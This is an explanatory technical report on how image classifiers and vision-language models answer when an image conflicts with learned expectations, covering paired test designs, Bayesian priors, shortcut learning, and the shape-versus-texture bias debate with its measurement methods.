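# How image classifiers behave when what an image shows conflicts with what is expected

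## What counts as a conflict between an image and its expected meaning

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "pneumonia". A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in text. Both learn from very large collections of examples what things look like and what usually goes together, such as cats and fur, boats and water, or hands and five fingers. A picture contains a semantic conflict when it breaks such a pattern, either because parts of it point to different answers or because it contradicts what is usually true of the things it shows. Researchers study how the programs answer in these cases, partly because unusual pictures are often the important ones in medical imaging, surveillance and driving.

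### From an image to an answer

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier passes these numbers through many layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one score for each possible label. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The program then outputs the label with the highest probability.

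To set a network's weights, the training procedure takes a labelled image, measures how much probability the network gave to the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this millions of times. The network gets labels but no definition of a boat, so any property of the image that carries information about the label will reduce the error. Such a property is called a cue, and it can be outline, surface, colour, setting or written words. If most photographs of boats contain water, then water is evidence for "boat", and training strengthens the weights that respond to it. When hull and water nearly always appear together, the training error is about the same whichever of them the network uses.

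A vision-language model usually joins two networks. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model, already trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, receives those lists and the question and produces the answer piece by piece. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that the model can learn expectations from text as well as from pictures, since text alone can teach it that chickens have two legs and that the American flag has 50 stars.

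A model's prior is what it has learned about what is usually true of a thing, before it processes the image. The model may learn this prior from text but still need a picture to trigger it. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the ears, legs or wheels in edited pictures, then replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy hardly changed. In their tests, then, recognising the animal in the picture was enough to trigger the prior about the usual number.

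### Five kinds of conflict

Experiments have concentrated on five kinds of conflict.

- Surface against shape. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited a photograph so that a suitcase carried a giraffe's pattern. The outline points to one answer and the surface to another.
- Arrangement of parts. A face with the mouth above the eyes has everything a face should have, in the wrong places.
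- Object against setting. Liang and colleagues also put a teddy bear in a snowy landscape, where "polar bear" becomes a tempting answer.
- Written words against object, such as a coffee mug with a paper label that reads "telephone".
- A familiar fact made false. Vo and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with five legs and birds with three.

The rival answer can come from the image or from the model's prior. The giraffe's pattern, the snow and the label are all in the picture, but the number four is nowhere in a picture of a five-legged dog, so only the prior can supply it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a regular pattern inside one image can also act as a prior. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dice-like cells that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. No model could have seen these grids before, yet the models often gave the answer that fitted the neighbouring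 cells.

An image can be rare without conflicting with any expectation, as with a photograph of an obscure beetle. Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *CAVE*, where they define an anomaly as a situation that disrupts an established expectation. A conflict also doesn't have to be impossible. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) object that most test sets show impossible things, which mixes up the ability to resist a prior with the ability to reason about a world that could not exist. One of their pictures shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that makes 114. When asked what the boy had written, most of the leading models answered 114.

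A conflict image differs from a noisy or blurred one because it still contains the information needed to answer correctly, and people can use that information. Alzahrani and colleagues showed their edited pictures to people for a few seconds each, and the majority answer was right for 97.5% of them, compared with 98.9% of the ordinary ones. Another of their tests separates conflict from poor visibility. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal or vehicle harder to recognise, and average accuracy across 16 models rose by 4.3 percentage points. If the original difficulty had been poor visibility, more blur should not have helped. The gain is small, but a sharp leg or feather is often enough to identify the animal, so the blur only partly prevented recognition.

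Adversarial perturbations also differ from conflicts in that people can't notice them. They are small changes to pixel values that an attacker computes to alter a network's output. A person looking at a perturbed image of a cat sees an ordinary cat, whereas a person looking at a semantic conflict can see what is odd and describe it.

### The right answer depends on the question

For an image of a five-legged dog, "dog" is the correct answer to what the animal is, and "five" is the correct answer to how many legs it has. In other cases, the correct answer is less clear. Liang and colleagues tested segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to whatever a text prompt names. They counted a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern as a suitcase and a teddy bear in the snow as a teddy bear. But when they re-rendered an airplane as cloud, keeping its shape, they counted "cloud" as the right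 answer, and when they turned a dove into amethyst, the right answer was "amethyst crystal". Three annotators checked the test cases. Even so, the wrong prompts in these last two examples are "real airplane" and "living dove", and the adjectives are much of the reason they are wrong. If the question were what the cloud is shaped like, the right answer would be "airplane".

Sometimes the useful answer is a report that something is odd. Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat this as a separate task with three steps: describe what is wrong, explain why it is wrong, and suggest how it might have happened. They collected 309 real photographs and screenshots with something amiss and 52 without. GPT-4o, the best of the eight models they tested and long since superseded, had more trouble noticing oddities than explaining them. With a plain prompt, it scored 51% at describing them on F1, a measure that penalises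 both missed and invented oddities. When told what the oddity was, it explained the problem acceptably 88% of the time.

Sometimes the only correct answer is to report the oddity. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) copied the tumour region from a brain scan made with one MRI setting into a scan made with another. No single setting accounts for the whole image, so a model should answer that the tumour and its surroundings do not match. A vision-language model can say this in words, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels can report it only if the list includes a label for it. Otherwise, its operator can at most set a probability below which the classifier declines to answer. Conceptual robustness, the ability studied in this report, can therefore mean either giving the right answer to the question or reporting that something is odd.

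The wording of the question also matters. Vo and colleagues used three prompts for each picture of an animal: how many legs does it have, count its legs, and is this an animal with four legs? A reader could take the last as a question about the species, which would make "yes" a defensible answer for a five-legged dog. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared question formats on the same images. On conflict images, eight models averaged 75.2% with yes/no questions and 66.9% when they had to pick from four options, one of which was the usual answer. Some of the multiple-choice questions ask what is unusual about the picture, which Ma and colleagues consider a flaw because it hints at the odd answer. Sun and colleagues' prompts instead push models towards the usual answer by stating the usual fact before asking, so their error rates may be higher than neutral wording would give.

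### The paired design and its three outcomes

A model may give a wrong answer about a conflict image for reasons unrelated to the conflict, such as being unable to count or misunderstanding the question. To narrow down the cause, researchers pair each conflict image (papers often call edited ones counterfactual images) with a matched ordinary image that lacks the conflict but is otherwise as similar as possible. They ask the model the same question about both images, usually showing one at a time. The ordinary image tests whether the model can handle the subject and the question.

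Answers to the conflict image fall into three groups. Correct answers state what the image shows, and prior-following errors state what is usually true. All remaining answers are "other", including random miscounts and, in the scheme of Sun and colleagues, vague or noncommittal replies. That scheme therefore groups a sensible refusal with random miscounts, so a test meant to reward caution would have to count the two separately.

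Suppose a model classifies 100 conflict images. It gets 45 right, wrongly gives the expected answer for 40, and makes other errors on 15. On the 100 matched ordinary images, it gets 90 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on conflict images | correct ÷ all conflict images | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% |
| Prior-following error rate | prior-following ÷ all conflict images | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
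| Other rate | other ÷ all conflict images | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% |
| Accuracy drop | ordinary accuracy − conflict accuracy | 90% − 45% = 45 points |
| Relative drop | accuracy drop ÷ ordinary accuracy | 45 ÷ 90 = 50% |
| Prior-following share of errors | prior-following ÷ (prior-following + other) | 40 ÷ 55 = 73% |

These invented numbers are close to real ones. The 16 models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images. On conflict images, an average of 49.5% of their answers were correct, 39.1% followed the prior, and 11.4% were something else.

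Papers name and define these measures differently, so they are easy to confuse. The "bias rate" of Vo and colleagues and the "PFER" of Sun and colleagues divide the number of answers that follow the prior by all answers, while the "commonsense collapse rate" of Chen and colleagues divides it by errors only. The model in the table would score 40% by the first definition and 73% by the second. The share of errors should also be compared with chance. On a four-option question where the usual answer is wrong, a model choosing at random among the three wrong options would follow the prior a third of the time. In the example, that would be about 18 of the 55 errors, well below the model's 40.

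A high score on ordinary images is weak evidence that a model is counting, because the prior and the picture agree and the model can score 90% by recall alone. A small drop in accuracy from ordinary to conflict images can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that, on yes/no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on conflict images (90.3%) than on ordinary ones (87.7%), in part because its score on ordinary images was the lowest of the eight models.

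Another assumption is that every model has the prior the researchers expect. Ma and colleagues tested this by asking models each question without the picture. These blind answers agreed across models less than 80% of the time, and models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing test sets correctly without the picture. To address this, they use each model's own blind answer as its prior and drop the items where that answer is already right. If the model in the example got ten of its 45 correct answers on such items, 90 images would remain, and its accuracy would be 35 ÷ 90, or 39%, with a prior-following rate of 40 ÷ 90, or 44%.

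### People and miscoloured playing cards

After a short glimpse, people also report what they expected to see. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe through a tachistoscope, a device that exposes a picture for a controlled time. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

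The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise an ordinary card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every ordinary card within 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about one trick card in ten after a full second. All but one of them reported a trick card as a normal one at some point. When shown the red six of spades, some said "six of spades" and others "six of hearts", and most had a steady preference for going by shape or by colour. Half the students gave compromise reports of the red trick cards, such as a purple six of spades. Sixteen became confused for a while, and one of them said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" The question of which cue decides when two disagree also arises with neural networks, where a formula for shape bias measures the preference.

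Seeing trick cards reduced the time students needed for later ones. Students who saw a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds, and those who had already seen only normal cards needed 420, a difference that was not significant. After one trick card, students needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three they needed 84. Practice with the device cannot explain much of this improvement, since practice on normal cards did not help.

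Bruner and Postman concluded that expectation shapes perception itself, but this conclusion is less secure than the numbers they reported. They had coloured their cards with poster paint, and the red was slightly muddy. In *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception* (1969), Kempen, Hermans and colleagues repeated the experiment with properly printed cards. They again found denials, confusion and a benefit from experience, but no compromise colours. They argued that expectation affects what people report rather than what they see, although their main evidence for this was a separate experiment with nonsense syllables. FORRT's online record of replications has an entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, that lists a 2011 study by Horner and Tung with a mixed outcome and quotes them as finding no support for the idea that people resist incongruity.

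When a model answers "four" for a five-legged dog, the answer alone does not show whether the model failed to detect the fifth leg or detected it but gave more weight to the prior that dogs have four. It also does not show that following the prior was unreasonable, since the usual answer may well be the best available guess after a glimpse of 10 milliseconds.

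## What theory predicts when evidence and expectation disagree

Sometimes the usual answer is the right one to give about an unusual picture. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, specifies when. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two answers before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this image would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which compare the probabilities of the two answers after looking.

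Suppose one hand in 1,000 has six fingers and the rest have five, so the prior odds of six are 1 to 999. A six-fingered hand might be 100 times as likely as a five-fingered one to produce a blurred photograph that seems to show an extra finger. The posterior odds of six are then 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, so "five" is still the better answer. For a sharp photograph, this likelihood ratio might be 100,000, which makes the probability of six about 99%. "Six" becomes the better answer when the ratio passes 999.

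An observer should therefore follow the prior only when the image is unclear. This assumes that missing a sixth finger is as bad as reporting one that isn't there. If missing one were more than about ten times as bad, the observer should report a sixth finger even when its probability is only 9%.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a real photograph, so tests need a human baseline. If people see six fingers, the image contains enough evidence to overcome the prior, and a model that answers "five" has made a mistake. If people also answer "five", the image may be too unclear. This baseline is imperfect because people rely on priors too, as with the trick playing cards. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) notes that many visual illusions have a Bayesian interpretation. The baseline also depends on viewing time, so some model answers would count as mistakes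 if people had viewed the image unhurriedly, but not if they had only glimpsed it.

The test can also change people's priors. If half the hands in a test have six fingers, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the blurred photograph now gives a 99% probability of six. A person who notices how common six-fingered hands are in the test has an advantage over a model that receives each picture separately.

### Why training can favour the wrong cue

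Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence of known strength, but a network has to learn from examples which cues count as evidence. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched the labels.

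At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on test images from the same source, so finding out which rule the network learned requires an image in which the cues conflict, such as a star in the corner where moons appeared. Collecting more images does not help if the same cues keep appearing together. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

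LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a model can favor a shortcut even when a better cue is available. Each example in their artificial data is a list of entries equal to +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ. The third entry, the shortcut, agrees with the label almost all the time. It is less reliable than the true rule but requires only one entry instead of a combination of two.

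In their proof, a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and does so exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so those examples barely change the network further, and it learns little of the true rule. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, the network could have learned the true rule from about the same amount of data.

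An ideal observer who knew how reliable each cue was would ignore the third entry, so these errors, unlike the caution in the six-finger example, are not reasonable. The proof covers only a two-layer network and requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero. When that share stayed constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

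Another theoretical analysis, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), concludes that computing each training update from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours the intended cue. This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, since their network also trained on random batches. But their proof requires very large batches, which make the updates less random, so both results may hold. Neither predicts which cue a particular large network will use.

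### Ignoring changes that matter

A network that relies on a few cues can fail to respond to changes in everything else. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same even when the meaning of the image changes. For example, a model asked how many legs a dog has might answer "four" both for an ordinary dog and for the same dog with a fifth leg. Adversarial perturbations exploit the opposite failure, excessive sensitivity, in which the output changes although the meaning does not.

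To see what a classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. Only 1,000 of those numbers, one per class, determine the label. The researchers took these 1,000 from one photograph and the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. Each resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A similar attack worked on a conventional network. The pictures are artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often a camera would produce such a case.

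Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but does not encourage it to use further evidence once it can do so. In one experiment they gave each handwritten digit a background texture that matched its class. A standard network made no errors in training, but when the researchers paired digits and textures at random, it got 87.8% wrong, close to the 90% expected from a classifier that uses only the texture. A modified loss, which discourages the network from leaving information about the class in the numbers it does not use for its prediction, reduced the error of their reversible network from 73.7% to 60.0%.

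Making a network less sensitive does not solve this problem and can make it worse. The usual defence, adversarial training, teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that distance in pixel values is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a larger amount of noise may leave it a 3. If the fixed distance is large enough to include the 5, a network that meets its training objective must call it a 3. If the distance is smaller, harmless noise just outside it can still fool the network. Constructing a distance measure that avoids both errors would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

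They demonstrated this on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a black-to-white scale of 0 to 1, could alter its answer. One of the researchers redrew 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of them. The guarantee held, but the correct answer had changed for most of these images. Every defended network they compared also did worse than an undefended one on the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers. All of these experiments used handwritten digits, the only images for which such strong defences existed at the time.

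### Robust classifiers compared with people

More recently, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used more complex images to test whether making classifiers resistant to tiny changes also gives them human-like categories. The study compared four adversarially trained classifiers in pairs. For each pair, a search procedure adjusted the input to an image generator until the two classifiers gave different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", with high confidence. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 images, so every image received ten judgments.

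On the images made to target them, the four classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would (50%). The majority judgment of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers' accuracy stayed near 50%.

The researchers selected images on which the two targeted classifiers gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. This meant the average score across all four classifiers had to be about 50%. The individual scores could still have differed. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. The informative finding is therefore that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

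The comparison is less extreme for 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with participants significantly more often. The gap between classifiers and people might be smaller on images that had not been selected because similar classifiers disagreed about them. Since Reznik and colleagues included no undefended classifier, the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training had moved the models closer to people or further away.

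### Classes without a clear border

All of this assumes that there is a right answer. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, analyses cases with ambiguous classes. An adversarial Doppelgänger is an input that people cannot tell apart from another input, but that the classifier labels differently. Kamberov considers a classification problem well defined only if some classifier can use all the labels and still give the same label to any two inputs that people cannot tell apart.

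Many problems fail this condition because two images can each look the same as a third but different from each other. Suppose people cannot see a difference in length of less than 2%. A line of 100 millimetres then looks the same as one of 101, which looks the same as one of 102, and so on up to 200. Any classifier that calls the first line "short" and the last one "long" must therefore give different labels to two neighbouring lines that look identical. No training can prevent this, and a third label, such as "unclear", would only add another point where it happens.

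Counting fingers poses the same difficulty if the extra finger can range from a barely visible bump to a full digit. For some hands in between, "five" and "six" are both defensible, and a test that marks one of them wrong is measuring where its designers set the cutoff.

When a problem is well defined, this kind of robustness need not reduce accuracy. Kamberov proves that if every input has a non-negligible share of lookalikes, a sufficiently accurate classifier mislabels an input only when it labels one of that input's lookalikes differently. Correcting those mistakes therefore improves both accuracy and robustness.

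### Measuring the strength of a prior

The six-finger calculation assumed a frequency of 1 in 1,000. A trained model's prior depends on its data and training, so researchers have to measure it rather than derive it from theory. They usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In powers of ten, the prior odds of six fingers are about −3. The blurred photograph adds 2, which gives −1, or odds of about 1 to 10. The sharp one adds 5, which gives 2, or odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of six.

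Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested whether vision-language models behave in this additive way. They asked each question without the image to measure how strongly the model favoured the usual answer, then showed the conflict image with different amounts of blur or noise. In ten of the 11 open models, a less clear image and a stronger prior each made the usual answer reliably more likely, and the two effects added up much as the rule predicts. But together they explained only 3–10% of the variation in the models' answers, as measured by deviance (a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the outcomes), so the theory predicts individual answers poorly.

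Both measurements are crude. The same blur can erase a small object and leave a large one recognisable. A question asked without a picture may also miss an expectation that the picture would trigger, as in the counting tests of Alzahrani and colleagues.

An additive rule does much better when researchers measure the evidence separately for every example. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied images that contradicted an accompanying text. They recorded a model's preference between the two answers with only the image, with only the text, and with neither, then used these to predict its preference with both. The predictions explained 69–86% of the variance in four models. This figure concerns the strength of a preference rather than which answer the model chose, so it is not directly comparable with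 the 3–10%.

Two of the four models gave visual evidence a fitted weight roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times that of textual evidence, while a third weighted them about equally or gave the text slightly more. In one model, the prior had only 53–66% of the weight that Bayes' rule implies. Barua and colleagues varied the quality of the image and the text but did not vary the prior independently, so their results do not show how far a stronger prior would have shifted the answers.

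## Experiments that combine one object's shape with another's surface

Barua and colleagues could measure each source of evidence separately because one was a picture and the other was text. An object's outline and surface are part of the same picture, so researchers have to separate them before they can make them conflict. In the best-known experiment, researchers put the surface of one object on the outline of another and recorded which of the two objects a network classified the image as.

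*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape or by their surface, which was disputed at the time. The literature usually calls the surface cue "texture". Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, and they then dominated image classification. Most were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most researchers assumed that these networks assemble edges into shapes and recognise objects by them. But the networks could also classify pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled, and they did badly on line sketches, which suggested that they relied on texture.

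### How the images are made

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of surfaces, three for each class. The elephant pictures showed a patch of skin that filled the frame. Bottles have no characteristic skin, so their pictures showed many bottles side by side. All four networks classified every one of these pictures correctly, so a network that later failed to name the cat had recognised it in the original photograph.

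A technique called style transfer merges a photograph of an object with a picture of a surface. It uses a separate, already trained network whose layers record which visual features occur at which positions. The program keeps the photograph's features and their positions, which preserves the object's layout. From the surface picture, it keeps only how strongly pairs of features occur together across the whole picture, regardless of position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image in small steps until the image matches the photograph's layout and the surface picture's feature combinations. One resulting image showed a cat covered in elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this image, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

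The 160 photographs and 48 surfaces can be paired in 7,680 ways. Geirhos and colleagues made images from 1,280 of these pairs, 80 per class. In 80 of the images, the shape and the surface come from the same class, which leaves 1,200 conflict images.

Ten people saw all 1,280 images, each for a fifth of a second. A noise pattern followed every image to limit further processing, and the participants then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

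### The shape-bias formula

The score from this experiment is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

A shape answer names the class of the outline, and a texture answer names the class of the surface. The score is the percentage of shape answers among these two kinds, excluding answers that name neither class. It ranges from 0%, when every counted answer matches the surface, to 100%, when every one matches the outline, and so measures the classifier's preference between the two cues.

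When their answers matched either the shape or the texture in the image, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks did so 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16) of the time. The claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture comes from these results.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias toward texture to the training images and tested this by changing them. They used a faster form of style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that a lemur's outline still predicted the label "lemur" but its surface no longer did. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%.

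They also checked that the repainting had removed the local clues. A ResNet-50 modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the stylised ones after training on them. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylised images.

The network trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both collections and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs classified 76.7% correctly. Training on both also made the network more resistant to noise, fog and most other kinds of image damage, but the network trained only on stylised images did worse than the standard one on blurred images.

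### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to experiments with these images. Style transfer copies more than texture, since a "bottle surface" still contains small bottles with contours and colours. It also applies the surface to both the object and the background, so a network that adds up evidence from all parts of the image receives more evidence for the surface class. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

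They instead measure cue reliance by removing one cue from an ordinary photograph and checking how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs from 16 classes. They removed texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, removed colour by converting the image to grey, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid mainly disturbs the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape (the contours of individual parts). Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names instead of icons.

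The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and three of the 12 networks kept.

| Observer | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

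A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. A vision transformer trained with CLIP to match pictures with their captions behaved more like people than any other network tested.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The first column of results also shows that the standard ResNet-50 relies on the overall outline about as much as on texture. But it still relied on texture far more than people did. Without texture, it lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2% of theirs.

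Part of the disagreement is about words. Geirhos and colleagues treat a row of small bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues treat it as a collection of local shapes. If a network responds to medium-sized details wherever they occur, the first group would say it follows texture and the second would say it follows local shape.

### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, kept the comparison of shape with texture but criticised both the images and the formula for shape bias. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although the first model rarely recognises either. A model's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

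Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. An ImageNet network has 1,000 labels, but the standard test considers only a preselected few. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test can discard "rabbit" and count the answer as "cat". Across the ImageNet networks that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy on the original conflict images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the restricted labels, but 4% and 21% with all 1,000. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 40% with the restricted labels and 16% with the full set.

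Researchers tested whether style transfer separates shape from texture by comparing stylised images with purer images of shape. Across classes, networks' accuracy on the stylised shapes rose and fell with their accuracy on edge drawings, but hardly with their accuracy on silhouettes, so the stylised images convey the overall outline poorly. Accuracy on the stylised textures was also related to accuracy on the shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contained some shape information.

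People had trouble with the textures as well. When 88 participants tried to identify the shapes and textures, their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of their images seemed hard to recognise. The 95.9% may therefore be so high partly because people who could not tell what the surface was answered by shape instead.

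Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The images present each cue in as pure a form as possible, and people inspected every image. Agreement among participants rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

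The new score uses the position of the correct label in the model's full ranking of 1,000 labels:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct label)

The shape's class and the texture's class are each scored by their rank in the classifier's output, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. These scores give the classifier's sensitivity to shape and its sensitivity to texture. Its preference for texture is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means no preference. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones.

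The two tests also give different results for how training changes a network. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50. The old test showed no significant effect for methods designed to strengthen shape recognition, but a large shift towards shape after adversarial training, a defence that is not aimed at shape. REFINED-BIAS showed the reverse, as Kim and colleagues had expected. They count this match as evidence that their test is valid, but that argument depends on their expectations being correct.

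Their experiment with numerical precision is more persuasive, because it needs fewer assumptions. Storing a network's numbers with fewer bits makes it less accurate. As they reduced the precision from 32 bits to two, the preference for shape measured by the old test grew, while sensitivity to both shape and texture fell on REFINED-BIAS. A growing preference for shape would make the network look more like a person, which should not happen as it loses its ability to recognise objects.

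A drawback of REFINED-BIAS is that a model that recognises pure shapes better than pure textures will not necessarily favour shape when the two conflict in one image. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so an apparent preference for shape could partly mean that clocks are easier to recognise than corals.

### Matching the damage

Removal tests can also be hard to interpret. If accuracy drops more without local shape than without texture, the network may rely more on local shape, or shuffling the image may have destroyed more information than smoothing it. Burgert and colleagues' checks suggest that the removals were unequal. At settings close to those in their main test, the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture, whereas shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the measured shape.

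Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that these two measurements are not on the same scale. For example, moving a picture sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its shape score without making the object harder to recognise. They propose a Semantic Degradation Index, which instead measures how much harder each alteration makes it to tell the classes apart.

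To calculate it, a program describes every image by the strength of coarse and fine patterns in each of 21 regions, using a fixed formula and no neural network. From the unaltered images, it then works out the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 classes. In this space it calculates

separability = spread between classes ÷ spread within classes

and compares the value for the altered images with the value for the originals:

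index = 1 − (separability after alteration ÷ separability before)

For instance, if the separability falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the index is 0.75. An index of 0 means the classes are as distinct as before.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to remove texture and warped them on a grid to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They compared accuracy at strengths where the two alterations had similar index values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. Five vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both alterations.

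The matching may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the unmatched results of Jiang and colleagues point the same way. In those results, at one representative setting of each alteration, four of the five convolutional networks did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Only EfficientNet did better under blur, by about three points. Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, using warping instead of shuffled squares and ordinary blur instead of the filter that preserves edges. Shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet, and blur weakens real ones, so the new pair probably damaged shape less and everything else more. This change may explain as much of the reversal as the index does.

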